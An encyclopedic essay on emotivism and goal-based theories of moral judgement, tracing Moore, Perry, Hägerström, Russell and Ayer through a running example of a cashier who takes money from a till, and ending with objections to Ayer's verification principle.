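# Emotivism and goal-based accounts of moral judgement

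## What a moral sentence might be doing

Emotivism is a theory about the meaning of moral language. It holds that a person who calls an act wrong expresses disapproval of the act rather than describing it, so the verdict is neither true nor false. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the best-known statement of the theory in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson worked out a fuller version between 1937 and 1944. Their opponents hold that moral claims are descriptions like any others. Some of these opponents think moral claims are about desires, interests or ends, so that to call an act wrong is to say that it gets in the way of something somebody wants or aims at. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral words mean, whether there are moral facts, and how anyone could know them.

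A cashier takes forty pounds from a shop's till to pay an overdue electricity bill. One colleague, Ruth, says, "Taking that money was wrong." Another, Omar, says that it wasn't. The example uses "taking" rather than "stealing" because "stealing" already hints at a verdict, and the puzzle is what "wrong" contributes by itself. Ruth's sentence has the same grammar as "Taking that money was quick", and everyone knows how to check that. It is much less clear what would settle whether taking the money was wrong, or whether there is anything to settle.

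### Four readings

Perhaps Ruth is reporting an attitude, either her own or a group's. Subjectivism is the view that moral sentences do this, and that they are true if the speaker or group has the attitude reported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* lists versions based on the approval of the speaker, of the speaker and her friends, of her society, or of everybody. On the first version, Ruth has said that she disapproves of the taking, and she is mistaken only if she has misread her own feelings. If she is reporting her society's attitude, she can go wrong more easily, and an opinion poll could check her claim.

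Ruth may instead be talking about what the act did. On a goal-based account, a moral claim states a fact about whether something satisfies or frustrates a desire, interest or end. She might mean, for example, that the taking made it harder for the staff to trust one another with the till. Goal-based accounts differ over whose ends count. In the utilitarian version that Ayer describes and rejects, everyone's ends count, and the right act is the one that would probably bring the greatest balance of satisfied over unsatisfied desire. In other versions, what counts is the ends of the person who acts, or whatever end the speakers have in view. Many of these accounts are forms of moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* defines natural facts as those people know scientifically, though it acknowledges difficulties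 over what counts as science.

There is no sharp border between subjectivism and goal-based accounts. A theory on which "good" means "desired" falls roughly on that border, and Ayer grouped subjectivists and utilitarians together as people who turn moral judgements into a branch of psychology or sociology. The most useful way to tell the two accounts apart is by the mistakes Ruth could make. If she is only reporting her own disapproval, she need only look inward, but if she is making a claim about trust among the staff, she can know her own mind perfectly and still be wrong, because the taking may not have harmed that trust.

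Non-naturalists think that both of these readings leave out what Ruth is talking about. They hold that moral properties exist and are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. On this view Ruth states a fact, and the wrongness she describes is a further fact beyond any facts about feelings or consequences. The standard example is the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore's theory of goodness in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* warns against the common practice of treating "irreducible" and "non-natural" as synonyms. The basic properties of physics are natural even though they reduce to nothing further. Moore at one stage held that rightness was non-natural but reducible, since he thought that being right just was being the action with the best outcome. There is also no agreed test for what makes a property natural.

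The emotivist denies both that there is any such further fact and that Ruth was trying to state one. Emotivism is the view that moral sentences express the speaker's feelings and serve to arouse similar feelings in others. Ayer compares saying "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" to saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. The tone shows how the speaker feels but adds nothing to what she has stated about the theft.

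| Reading | What would make Ruth's sentence true | State of mind it conveys | What Ruth and Omar disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism (speaker version) | Ruth disapproves of the taking | Her belief that she disapproves | Possibly nothing: each reports a different person's attitude |
| Goal-based account | The taking frustrated the relevant desire, interest or end | Her belief that it did | Whether it did, provided that they have the same end in mind |
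| Non-naturalism | The taking had the irreducible property of being wrong | Her belief that it had this property | Whether it had this property |
| Emotivism | Nothing: her verdict is neither true nor false | Her disapproval | No matter of fact, or none that "wrong" stands for; their attitudes clash |

Most of the arguments between these camps start from the last column. If Ruth reports her attitude and Omar reports his, both reports can be true, just as one can be hungry and the other not. That is odd, because they seem to be contradicting each other. A goal-based account has the same problem whenever the two have different ends in mind, since the taking may have both damaged trust among the staff and kept the cashier's lights on. Emotivists accept that Ruth and Omar need not hold conflicting beliefs, and Stevenson held that their quarrel is between attitudes that cannot both be satisfied.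 Non-naturalists can account for the contradiction most easily. Their difficulty is in the first column, because they have to explain what the extra fact is and how Ruth could have detected it.

### "Ouch" and "I am in pain"

Subjectivism and emotivism are easy to confuse because both explain Ruth's words by her disapproval. They differ over whether she is reporting that disapproval, as subjectivists hold, or expressing it.

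If Ruth stubs her toe, she can describe her condition by saying "I am in pain" or express it by saying "Ouch!" LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, a chapter from Paul Kroeger's semantics textbook, gives several tests for the difference. A speaker can negate a description ("I am not in pain") or turn it into a question ("Are you in pain?"), but "Not ouch" is not English. A speaker can also describe past pain or someone else's pain, whereas "Ouch" normally expresses the speaker's own pain at that moment. Finally, a listener can challenge a description. In one of the chapter's examples, a patient says he has just felt a sharp pain, and his dentist calls this a lie because the patient has had a double dose of anaesthetic. That reply would make no sense if the patient had only cried "Ouch!" A patient who faked the cry would be insincere, but he would not have said anything false, as he would by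 saying "I am in pain" when he wasn't.

Subjectivists think that "Taking that money was wrong" works like "I am in pain", while emotivists think it works like "Ouch", or like booing, which shows dislike without stating it. Ayer illustrates the difference with "Tolerance is a virtue". If subjectivists are right, someone who replies "You don't approve of it" contradicts the speaker, who said that he did approve. If Ayer is right, the reply contradicts nothing, because the speaker made no statement about his feelings or anything else.

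Ayer notes that a person who says "I am bored" in a weary voice both reports boredom and expresses it. He argues that the person could express boredom without reporting it, since they could show it just as well by tone and gesture while talking about something unrelated.

On the textbook's tests, "wrong" behaves at first sight like a descriptive word, which is a problem for the emotivist. Omar can say that the taking was not wrong, ask whether it was, or tell Ruth that what she said is false. He can also wonder whether it would have been wrong a century ago. An emotivist has to reply either that the grammar misleads or that moral words carry description and feeling together, as many ordinary words do. "Garrulous", for example, picks out much the same people as "talkative" but adds a note of disapproval. The second reply gives up the purest form of the theory, which many later writers have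 been willing to do. The most technical objection to emotivism grew out of the way moral words behave under "not" and "if".

Some philosophers doubt that moral sentences can express disapproval without reporting it. They argue, roughly, that if the rules of English make it proper for Ruth to call the taking wrong exactly when she disapproves of it, then her disapproval looks like the condition under which her sentence is true, and emotivism becomes subjectivism again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that proper use and truth are different things. It is proper for Ruth to say "Grass is green" when she believes that grass is green, but nobody concludes that the colour of grass depends on her beliefs. This reply seems to block the step from proper use to truth, but it leaves open what kind of meaning an expression of disapproval has.

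### Truth, belief and motivation

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "The till was forty pounds short" is truth-apt even if nobody ever counts the money, but "Ouch" and "Close the till!" are not. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs and that moral sentences are truth-apt. Subjectivism, goal-based accounts and non-naturalism are all forms of cognitivism. A cognitivist need not think that any moral sentence is true. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, agree that Ruth means to state a fact, but hold that there are no moral facts and that she and everyone else who makes moral claims therefore speak falsely.

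Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are fundamentally attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, rather than beliefs. Emotivism is its early form. Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and such attitudes by their direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* uses to introduce the subject. Beliefs have to fit the world. If Omar believes that the till is full but it is empty, his belief is mistaken. Desires work the other way round. If he wants the till to be full but it is empty, his desire is not mistaken, and he has reason to fill the till.

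Those who deny that moral sentences express beliefs usually also deny that they are truth-apt, that is, capable of being true or false. The early emotivists denied this outright. Many of their successors are more careful, because "true" has a modest sense in which calling a sentence true only affirms it. In that sense, someone who shares Ruth's disapproval can say "It is true that taking that money was wrong". Later non-cognitivists therefore tend to deny only that moral sentences are true or false in some weightier sense, and how much of the original contrast survives is still an open question.

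One reason to think that moral judgements are attitudes is their apparent connection to action. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated against it. If Ruth calls the taking wrong and then helps herself from the same till without reluctance, an internalist will doubt that she meant what she said. Emotivism can explain this because it treats a sincere moral judgement as an expression of disapproval, which requires disapproving, just as sincere cheering requires being on the team's side. The connection is harder for a cognitivist to explain, at least if David Hume was right that belief alone never moves anyone to act, because Ruth could believe that the taking frustrated some end without caring about that end.

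Internalism is disputed, however. The standard counterexample is the amoralist, who judges acts wrong but is unmoved. If such people are possible, the simple emotivist explanation implies a tighter link between judgement and motivation than there is. Some non-cognitivists answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Others claim only that moral judgements normally motivate people, or that they motivate rational people, but many cognitivists can accept that too. So only the strong form of internalism favours emotivism, and the amoralist is a possible counterexample to that form.

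### Agreement about the act, disagreement about the word

An emotivist and a goal theorist could agree about what the cashier did and still disagree about what Ruth meant by "wrong". They could agree that the cashier took forty pounds, that the bill was overdue, that the owner noticed, that the staff have trusted one another less since, and that Ruth disapproves while Omar does not. They could both disapprove too. The goal theorist thinks that Ruth used "wrong" to state one of these facts, perhaps the loss of trust. The emotivist thinks that the list of facts was complete before she used the word, and that using it added an attitude but no further fact. Investigating the cashier further would not settle this, because they disagree about English and the minds of its speakers.

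Ayer allowed that someone could invent a language in which "wrong" stood for some empirical fact, and that adopting it might even be desirable. He claimed only that English as people speak it does not work that way. He also set aside one use of the word. An anthropologist who writes that a practice "is wrong" among a certain people may mean only that it offends their moral sense, and that is a sociological statement whichever theory of moral language is right. Emotivists and their opponents disagree about the use in which speakers pass judgement themselves.

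A theory of what "wrong" means is therefore separate from a view about which acts are wrong. Philosophers call the study of meaning second-order and the study of which acts are wrong first-order. An emotivist can condemn the cashier as fiercely as anyone, even if a non-naturalist excuses her. Ayer thought that a strictly philosophical book on ethics should contain no moral pronouncements. Smart (1984), a utilitarian in his first-order views, likewise described his *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* as a book "about rather than in ethics", though he admitted that his preferences showed in places. The history of philosophy supports the separation fairly well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* notes that George Berkeley, John Stuart Mill, Moore and the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare all held some form of utilitarianism while disagreeing radically about what moral claims are.

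Goal-based accounts separate the meaning of moral sentences from moral questions less cleanly than emotivism does. Naturalists in metaethics have tended to be utilitarians, because if "wrong" means "frustrates more desire than it satisfies", then whoever establishes what the taking did to everyone's desires has also established whether it was wrong. A theory of meaning has then settled a moral question. A goal theorist can avoid this by leaving any particular end out of the definition, as Stephen Finlay does in his end-relational theory. On that theory, "ought" refers to what makes an implicit end most likely, and the end varies with the conversation. This keeps the theory neutral about the cashier, but it also makes it easier for Ruth and Omar to talk past each other.

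## Value as the object of desire, and the first emotive theories, 1903 to 1935

In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined, whether in terms of desire, pleasure or anything else. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he explains that he means a definition that analyses the thing a word stands for, not one that records how English speakers use the word. A horse can be analysed into parts, such as four legs, a head and a heart, in a certain arrangement. Yellow has no parts, so it cannot be analysed this way. Physicists can say which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but the vibrations are not what people see.

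Moore thought that goodness, like yellow, was simple. All good things might share some other property, such as being pleasant, just as all yellow things give off a certain kind of light. He used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that this other property is goodness.

### The open question argument

Moore tests his view on the definition of "good" as what we desire to desire, which he considers one of the more plausible definitions.

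1. Suppose that "A is good" means "A is one of the things we desire to desire".
2. Now ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. This question is perfectly intelligible, and it asks about the desire exactly what we first asked about A.
3. If the definition were correct, the question would mean "Is the desire to desire A one of the things we desire to desire?" In other words, do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?
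4. Nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind.
5. So the definition is wrong.

Moore adds a simpler version, which is the one most people remember. We can meaningfully doubt whether everything we desire to desire is good, even if it is all good. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", we would be doubting whether what we desire to desire is what we desire to desire. Moore invites readers to repeat the test with "pleasant", "desired", "approved" and any other candidate, and expects the question to stay open every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the argument works equally well for other moral words, since one can ask whether an act that maximises pleasure is right.

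The argument assumes that when two phrases have the same meaning, people who understand both will see this on reflection. That is doubtful, because people can use a word correctly for years and still find a good analysis of it surprising. Later philosophers replied that some identities have to be discovered, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Moore conceded faults in his first presentation in an unfinished preface to a second edition. Even so, anyone who defines "good" needs to explain why the question seems open.

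Moore also did not consider that "good" might express an attitude instead of standing for anything. He thought that the word must stand for something complex, stand for something simple, or mean nothing at all. He quickly dismissed the last option, arguing that someone who wonders whether a thing is good is in a different state of mind from someone who wonders whether it is pleasant or desired. That shows at most that "good" has some meaning of its own, not that it stands for something.

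### Moore on disagreement

Moore's other argument, in the chapter "The Objectivity of Moral Judgements" of his book *Ethics* (1912), is against subjectivism. Suppose a man who calls an action right is asserting only that he has a certain feeling towards it. Then whenever he has the feeling, what he says is true and the action really is right. Since people's feelings about the same action differ, one action will often be both right and wrong.

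Some people are willing to accept that result, so Moore rests his case on a different one. If one man says that an action is right, another says that it is not, and each is talking only about his own feelings, then neither contradicts the other, just as two men don't contradict each other when one says "I like sugar" and the other says "I don't like sugar". But Moore says that two men who disagree about whether an action is right sometimes do contradict each other, so they cannot both be merely reporting their feelings.

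Moore then considers whether people who make moral judgements might be reporting the feelings of their society. On this view, two members of the same society could contradict each other, but members of different societies still could not. Moore objects that a man can be certain that his society disapproves of an action and still think it right.

He grants that his argument leaves two possibilities open. People may only ever judge an action wrong when, and because, they have a certain feeling towards it, and moral judgements may have grown out of feelings in the distant past. Neither would show that a moral judgement is *about* a feeling.

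The argument depends on the premise that people who disagree about right and wrong sometimes contradict each other. Moore gives no argument for this premise beyond asking readers to look at the matter fairly. Ruth and Omar are certainly in conflict over the cashier, and two people with different tastes in sugar are not. That comparison does count against subjectivism, but people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. Much later Moore briefly conceded that Stevenson might be right about this, then withdrew the concession.

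### Perry's interest theory

Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, gave the most developed goal-based account of the period. Perry (1909) defined goodness as the fulfilment of interest, and moral goodness as the fulfilment of an "economy" of interests. He developed this account at length in *General Theory of Value* (1926). Its central formula, as quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Ralph Barton Perry*, is that value is "any object of any interest". In the preface, Perry (1926) promised a sequel on the varieties of "that same value". The sequel, *Realms of Value* (1954), restates the theory and replies to its critics.

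Perry uses "interest" to mean any attitude for or against something, such as liking, hoping, fearing or avoiding. Curiosity alone does not count. An interest need not be selfish, so a nurse's concern for her patient's recovery is as much an interest as her concern for her pay. *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, the opening chapter of the sequel, defines an interest as a train of events determined by the expectation of its outcome. Peace, for example, is an object of interest when people act because they expect their actions to bring it about or prevent it. Anything that is the object of a positive interest is good in the most general sense of the word.

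Goodness is then a relation, like being somebody's brother, and whether the relation holds is a matter of fact. The interest need not belong to the person judging. If Ruth sees that the cashier wants the electricity to stay on, she has to grant that it would be good, in this general sense, for it to stay on, even if she doesn't care herself.

This makes a great many things good, so Perry needs a way to rank them. In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation* he gives seven standards. Preference and intensity compare the objects of a single interest. For example, a thirsty woman may prefer tea to water, and she will value either more as her thirst grows. Strength compares one person's interests by which takes precedence when they compete for that person's energy. Duration, number and enlightenment (how far an interest rests on true beliefs) can compare anybody's interests, but only in those respects.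 Perry admits that the results can't be added together without arbitrary weights, since nothing fixes how much intensity is worth a year of duration.

The last standard, inclusiveness, avoids this problem. If one set of interests contains another, the larger set has everything the smaller one has and more, whichever way one measures. But inclusiveness can only compare a whole with its own parts.

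Perry explains moral good in terms of conflicting interests. He writes in *The Meaning of Morality* that morality is the attempt to harmonise these interests, first by preventing or ending their conflict and then by getting them to support one another. Within one person, this takes reflection. People review what they want, including what they will want tomorrow, and give each desire a limited place. Between people, it takes discussion and benevolence, by which Perry means an independent interest in another person's interests.

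He therefore separates two senses of "good" in *The Interpretation of Moral Concepts*. In the general sense, any positive interest makes its object good, but only harmoniously organised interests make something morally good. In *The Proof of Moral Knowledge* he calls the moral good "harmonious happiness".

### The cashier and the owner

The cashier wants to keep the electricity on, and the shop's owner wants the till to balance. Taking the forty pounds serves the cashier's interest and defeats the owner's, so on Perry's general definition it is good in relation to the cashier and bad in relation to the owner. Perry sees no more contradiction in this than in the saying that one man's meat is another man's poison.

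Comparing the two interests directly settles little. Preference, intensity and strength cannot be used to compare one person's interest with another's. The owner's interest will probably last longer, and the cashier's may rest on a mistake if the cashier expects nobody to notice the loss. But if the cashier has children at home, their interests are at stake too, and there is no rule for weighing their number against the longer duration of the owner's interest. Inclusiveness does not help either, because neither interest contains the other.

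Perry can rank the *arrangements*, however. Suppose the owner would have advanced the cashier forty pounds of wages. The electricity would have stayed on, and the owner would have got the money back on payday. The advance serves both people's interests and the taking serves only the cashier's, so the advance is better by the standard of inclusiveness, and we can say so without measuring how much either of them cares. Ruth's "Taking that money was wrong" could then mean that the taking defeated an interest which a more inclusive arrangement would have satisfied. She could be mistaken, because the owner might never give advances.

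If no such arrangement exists, one of the two has to lose and inclusiveness gives no ranking. Perry would look to discussion between the cashier and the owner, which might change their interests. The lack of a ranking is still a weakness in the theory, because people most need a moral verdict when nobody can find a way to satisfy everyone.

### Perry's answers to Moore

Moore's test seems to refute Perry, since one can obviously ask whether something that somebody wants is good. Perry considers a drug that an addict craves. Most people would call the drug bad because the craving is bad, which suggests that only the objects of *good* interests are good. That would make his definition circular. He replies that the drug is good in relation to the craving, while the craving is bad in relation to other interests, such as the addict's interest in health. Someone who asks whether the drug is really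 good is asking about those other interests, and the craving alone does not settle that question.

This explains why the question seems open while some interests have yet to be considered, but the explanation is less convincing once all of them have been counted. Someone could grant that an arrangement harmonises everybody's interests as well as possible and still ask whether it is good, perhaps because some of those interests are cruel.

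Perry also gives a deeper reply in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, where he denies that "value" has one established meaning for a definition to capture. People mean many things by it, and the theorist's job is to propose a meaning and defend it. A good proposal should respect existing usage, rely on clear and consistent concepts, and describe the facts of human life. Moore had complained that if one philosopher defines "good" as what is pleasant and another as what is desired, they can only argue about psychology or about words. With Perry's tests, they can also argue about which definition is better. He also thought that if goodness were a simple quality open to inspection, people who made a reasonable effort should be able to find it, and its defenders should agree about what they found.

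An open question does not refute a proposed definition, since the person proposing it never claimed that speakers already use the word that way. Perry can give this reply, but if Ruth and Omar are not using his definition, his theory no longer explains what they are disagreeing about, and an emotivist could accept the definition as a suggestion for a better vocabulary.

Moore also objected to drawing moral conclusions from definitions. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he discusses Jeremy Bentham, who seems to have defined "right" as conducive to the general happiness while also holding that the general happiness is the right end of action. Moore says that, under this definition, the claim about the right end of action is not an ethical principle and gives nobody a reason to pursue the general happiness. Similarly, if "morally good" just means "harmonious", telling someone who enjoys a fight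 that harmony is morally good gives them no reason to seek it. Perry accepted that his first principle needed a proof of some kind.

Moore's argument about sugar does not apply directly to Perry, because on Perry's account Ruth is not talking about her own feelings. But Perry holds that "good" and "bad" are incomplete until we say whose interest is in question, just as "above" and "below" are incomplete until we say above or below what. If Ruth means that the taking was bad for the owner and Omar means that it was good for the cashier, they are both right and have not contradicted each other. Perry can say that in moral talk they are both considering all the interests affected, so at most one of them is right. But this restores the contradiction only if they share that meaning, and Perry can no longer be sure that they do after his reply to the open question argument.

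Perry also observed, in 1954, that conflicting interests can both exist, as opposing forces can, whereas contradictory statements cannot both be true. By then Stevenson had made a similar distinction central to emotivism. Stevenson had worked closely with Perry at Harvard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, and later criticised interest theories.

### Hume and the first emotive theories

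Both sides can claim the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume as an ancestor. Emotivists like his remark that reason is the slave of the passions, and his view that we find the wickedness of an act only by looking at our own feelings. Goal theorists can point to his thesis that we approve of traits because they are useful or agreeable to someone. *Emotivism*, a chapter of the American philosopher Brand Blanshard's *Reason and Goodness* (1961), argues that Hume was less radical than he sounds, and that he thought a moral judgement was true if people in general felt favourably towards the act when they considered its consequences. The Finnish philosopher Edward Westermarck later took the judgement to report one person's feeling, and the emotivists went further and denied that it reported anything.

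The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström took this step in 1911, in his inaugural lecture at Uppsala, *On the Truth of Moral Propositions*. He argued that someone who examines an action can find out what happened, what it led to and how people feel about it, but will never find a further fact that it ought to be done. The "ought" comes from the feeling of the person considering the action, so a completely indifferent observer would find no value there. Hägerström concluded that moral ideas are neither true nor false, so a moral philosopher can study how people come to have them but cannot teach which of them are correct.

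Hägerström did less to explain why people take themselves to be describing actions. He suggested that the feeling and the idea of the action combine in the mind, so that the value seems to belong to the action. But if speakers attribute to actions a property that no action has, what they say looks false. Commentators still disagree about whether Hägerström was an emotivist or an error theorist. The lecture did not appear in English until 1964, and the British and American emotivists seem to have reached their views without it.

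C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards put forward the idea in English in about a page of *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), a book about language. They distinguish the symbolic use of words, to refer to things, from the emotive use, to express or arouse feelings. They suggest that "good" in Moore's sense is purely emotive. Adding "is red" to "this" extends the speaker's reference to other red things, whereas adding "is good" refers to nothing further but shows the speaker's attitude, and may lead others to share it or act on it.

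Every definition of "good" seems to leave something out, which Ogden and Richards identify as the word's emotional aura. If they are right, "good" can be indefinable without standing for a simple property, a possibility missing from Moore's list of options. Ayer gave Moore a similar answer in 1936.

Ogden and Richards made an exception for people who define "good". Someone who uses it to mean "what we approve of approving", for example, is making an assertion. Their view therefore left room for a goal-based account as a proposed definition, and Richards soon offered one. In *Principles of Literary Criticism* (1924) he counted as valuable anything that satisfies a desire without frustrating an equally or more important one.

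Their page on ethics does not explain how a word acquires an emotive use, or how people can give one another reasons for an attitude. Perry later objected to the idea that moral words are purely emotive. A man whose neighbours call him "a red" may get angry or may protest that he believes in capitalism, and either response makes sense because the word both insults and describes. Perry thought that "good" usually works the same way. He says that someone who calls Lincoln good because he hated war and freed the slaves is attributing humanity to Lincoln as well as admiring him. An emotivist could answer that Lincoln's humanity is the speaker's reason for the praise, not part of what "good" means.

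Bertrand Russell was a follower of Moore before he adopted the emotive view. In *The Elements of Ethics*, Russell (1910) acknowledged that he had based the essay largely on *Principia Ethica*. By the time of *Religion and Science* (1935), he thought that questions of ultimate value lay outside knowledge altogether. According to Russell, a man who says that something is good in itself is expressing a wish, roughly "Would that everybody desired this!", though he seems to be stating a fact, as if he had said that it was square. Russell thought that moral claims sound more objective than they are because this personal wish concerns everybody. He left questions about means to science, which can find out whether an act will bring about a given end.

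Russell's main reason was that he could find no argument to prove that anything has value in itself. We cannot show a colour-blind man that grass is green, but we can prove to him that he lacks an ability most people have. Russell thought that nothing similar was possible when people disagreed about ultimate values.

The formula is too broad, because someone can wish that everybody loved jazz without regarding indifference to jazz as a moral failing. Russell also said that disagreements about value are differences of taste, like a difference over oysters, where there is nothing to argue about. But his own analysis suggests that they are not like this. One person can eat the oysters while the other leaves them alone, but if Ruth wishes that everybody would want tills left untouched, and Omar wishes that everybody would want people in the cashier's position to take the money, the two wishes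 cannot both come true. Russell could have used this kind of conflict, in which neither person contradicts the other, to answer Moore's argument about sugar, but he did not develop it.

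## Ayer's argument of 1936

Ayer finished *Language, Truth and Logic* in 1935, when he was twenty-four. Two years earlier he had attended meetings of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a statement can inform us about the world only if experience could count for or against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, his German was uncertain, but he learned enough to bring the Circle's doctrine, logical positivism, to England.

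Moral judgements pose a problem for positivists. When Ruth says that taking the forty pounds was wrong, she seems to be telling Omar something, but it is hard to say what either of them could observe to confirm it. Ayer wrote his sixth chapter to deal with this problem. He considers what a moral judgement might state, rejects each possibility, and concludes that it states nothing.

### The verification principle

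Ayer's argument relies on the verification principle, which says that a sentence has literal meaning only if it is analytic or empirically verifiable. An analytic sentence, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean and tells us nothing about the world. A sentence is empirically verifiable if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true.

Ayer required only that a claim be verifiable in principle. In 1936 nobody could go and look for mountains on the far side of the moon, but people knew what looking would involve, so the claim that there are mountains there met his standard. The evidence did not have to be conclusive either. Observations cannot prove that arsenic is always poisonous, or establish beyond all doubt what happened in the remote past, but they can make such claims probable. Ayer wanted to exclude sentences like F. H. Bradley's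 about an "Absolute" that enters into evolution and progress but cannot itself evolve or progress. He could think of no observation that would bear on whether it was true. He allowed that such a sentence may mean a good deal to someone emotionally, and denied only that it states a fact.

### The elimination

Several definitions of "wrong" would make Ruth's verdict verifiable. She might mean that most people disapprove of the taking, that she disapproves of it, or that it left more desire frustrated than satisfied. Ayer says he finds such definitions very attractive for this reason. He still rejects them, because if "wrong" meant any of these things, a person would contradict himself by calling an act wrong while denying that it fit the definition, and Ayer thinks he would not.

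Ayer argues that "right" does not mean "generally approved", because people can say without contradiction that some generally approved actions are not right. Nor does it mean "approved by me", because a person can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. Ayer rejects utilitarian definitions for the same reason. Someone can say without contradiction that it is sometimes wrong to do what would produce "the greatest balance of satisfied over unsatisfied desire", and that some bad things are desired. This is a version of Moore's open question argument that tests for self-contradiction instead of asking whether a question is open.

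That seems to leave intuitionism, the view that people know moral truths by a kind of intellectual insight. Ayer agrees with intuitionists that nobody can define "wrong" in factual terms. But he objects that they cannot settle conflicts between intuitions. Ruth and Omar can count the money if they disagree about whether the till is short. If she intuits that the taking was wrong and he intuits that it was not, the intuitionist can offer no observation that would decide between them, and each can claim to know. On this view, moral statements are unverifiable, so by Ayer's principle they are not genuine statements.

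Ayer concludes that adding "wrong" to "You stole that money" expresses disapproval but states no further fact. "Stealing money is wrong" does not report a theft, so it has no factual content, and Ayer compares it to writing "Stealing money!!" He adds that moral words prompt action with varying force. "It is your duty to tell the truth" works as a firm command, "You ought to tell the truth" as a milder one, and "It is good to tell the truth" as little more than a suggestion. On his view, every definition of "wrong" fails because there is no concept to define. Wiggins (2010) reports that Ayer later thought Ogden and Richards had probably influenced him on this.

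Charles Pigden sets out the argument premise by premise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism*. The version below is roughly his, with "wrong" in place of "good".

1. "Wrong" does not mean the same as any expression for a natural property.
2. All empirical expressions stand for natural properties.
3. So "wrong" does not mean the same as any empirical expression.
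4. By the verification principle, a word of this kind has factual meaning only if it means the same as some empirical expression.
5. So "wrong" has no factual meaning.
6. But "wrong" is obviously not meaningless.
7. So it has a meaning of some other kind.

Moore accepted the same premise about natural properties and concluded that goodness was a non-natural property. Ayer reached a different conclusion only because he added the verification principle. Even if Ayer's argument succeeds, its conclusion is weaker than emotivism. A word with no factual meaning might express disapproval, but it might instead be used to give orders, and some other positivists treated moral sentences as commands.

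### Does the test of self-contradiction prove too much?

Ayer moves too quickly from "this does not sound self-contradictory" to "this is not self-contradictory". "There is a largest prime number" sounds consistent to anyone who does not know Euclid's proof, but it isn't. "This act frustrates everyone's desires but is not wrong" might likewise be self-contradictory without speakers noticing.

Ayer shares Moore's assumption that competent speakers recognise sameness of meaning when they reflect. Pigden points out that this leads to the paradox of analysis, which is that a correct definition could never tell such speakers anything new. Most philosophers escape the paradox by accepting that two expressions can have the same meaning without this being obvious. If they can, Ayer's test shows only that no definition of "wrong" in terms of desire is obviously correct.

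The test would also count against Ayer's own work. In the 1930s he held that statements about material objects can be translated into statements about actual and possible sense experiences. Anyone can say "There is a table next door, but no sequence of experiences would ever reveal it" without any sense of contradicting themselves. If that does not refute Ayer's analysis of tables, the corresponding remark about desire does not refute a goal-based analysis of "wrong". (He gave up the translation of material objects in 1947, though for other reasons.)

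The test gives some reason to doubt a definition. If nearly everyone feels that a definition leaves something out, its defenders need to explain why, and the utilitarian definitions of 1936 came without such an explanation. But Ayer tried only definitions that name a single fixed end, such as happiness. If the end varies with the conversation, as Finlay thinks, a speaker can say without contradiction that an act serves some end but is wrong, because the speaker may have a different end in mind.

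Ayer rejected goal-based definitions only as accounts of "our actual language", so his argument does not apply to Perry's definition of value, which Perry offered as a proposal. Ayer also explained why such proposals appeal to people. Societies tend to encourage conduct that seems to promote their members' contentment and to discourage the rest, so moral feelings are partly *caused* by beliefs about what serves people's ends. Ayer thought utilitarians had noticed this cause and mistaken it for a definition.

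### What is left without the verification principle

In his 1936 version of the verification principle, Ayer counted a statement as verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises do not entail alone. In the introduction to the second edition (1946), he admitted that every statement passes this test. For example, "Taking that money was wrong" and "If taking that money was wrong, the till is grey" together entail that the till is grey, which the second premise does not entail alone. Ayer's own example used the statement "the Absolute is lazy". He therefore required the added premises to be analytic or independently verifiable.

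The American logician Alonzo Church found a way around this in 1949. His construction works for any statement. For Ruth's, it uses the sentence "Either the till is closed and the light is on, or the door is shut and taking the money was not wrong."

- Suppose we observe that the till is open. That rules out the first half of the sentence, so the door must be shut. The sentence and one observation have together yielded another observation, so the sentence is verifiable by Ayer's revised rule.
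- Now suppose instead that taking the money was wrong. That rules out the second half, so the light must be on. Ruth's verdict, together with a verifiable sentence, has yielded an observation, so her verdict is verifiable too.

Ayer cannot defend the principle with the emotivist objection that Ruth's verdict states nothing and so cannot be part of an "either ... or" sentence in this way. He would be assuming that the verdict states nothing, which the principle was supposed to show.

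W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that the verification principle fails its own test, since it is neither analytic nor something that observation could confirm. Ayer replied in 1946 that he meant it as a definition of one proper sense of "meaning". This avoids the inconsistency, but people who believe in moral facts can reject the definition, and Ayer admitted that metaphysicians probably would. Pigden thinks Ross was wrong to call the principle self-refuting, and treats it instead as an empirical claim about language. He thinks the claim is false because it conflicts with what speakers plainly understand. For example, Ayer's version implies that the atheist's statement that there is no God is meaningless, as is the believer's statement that there is one.

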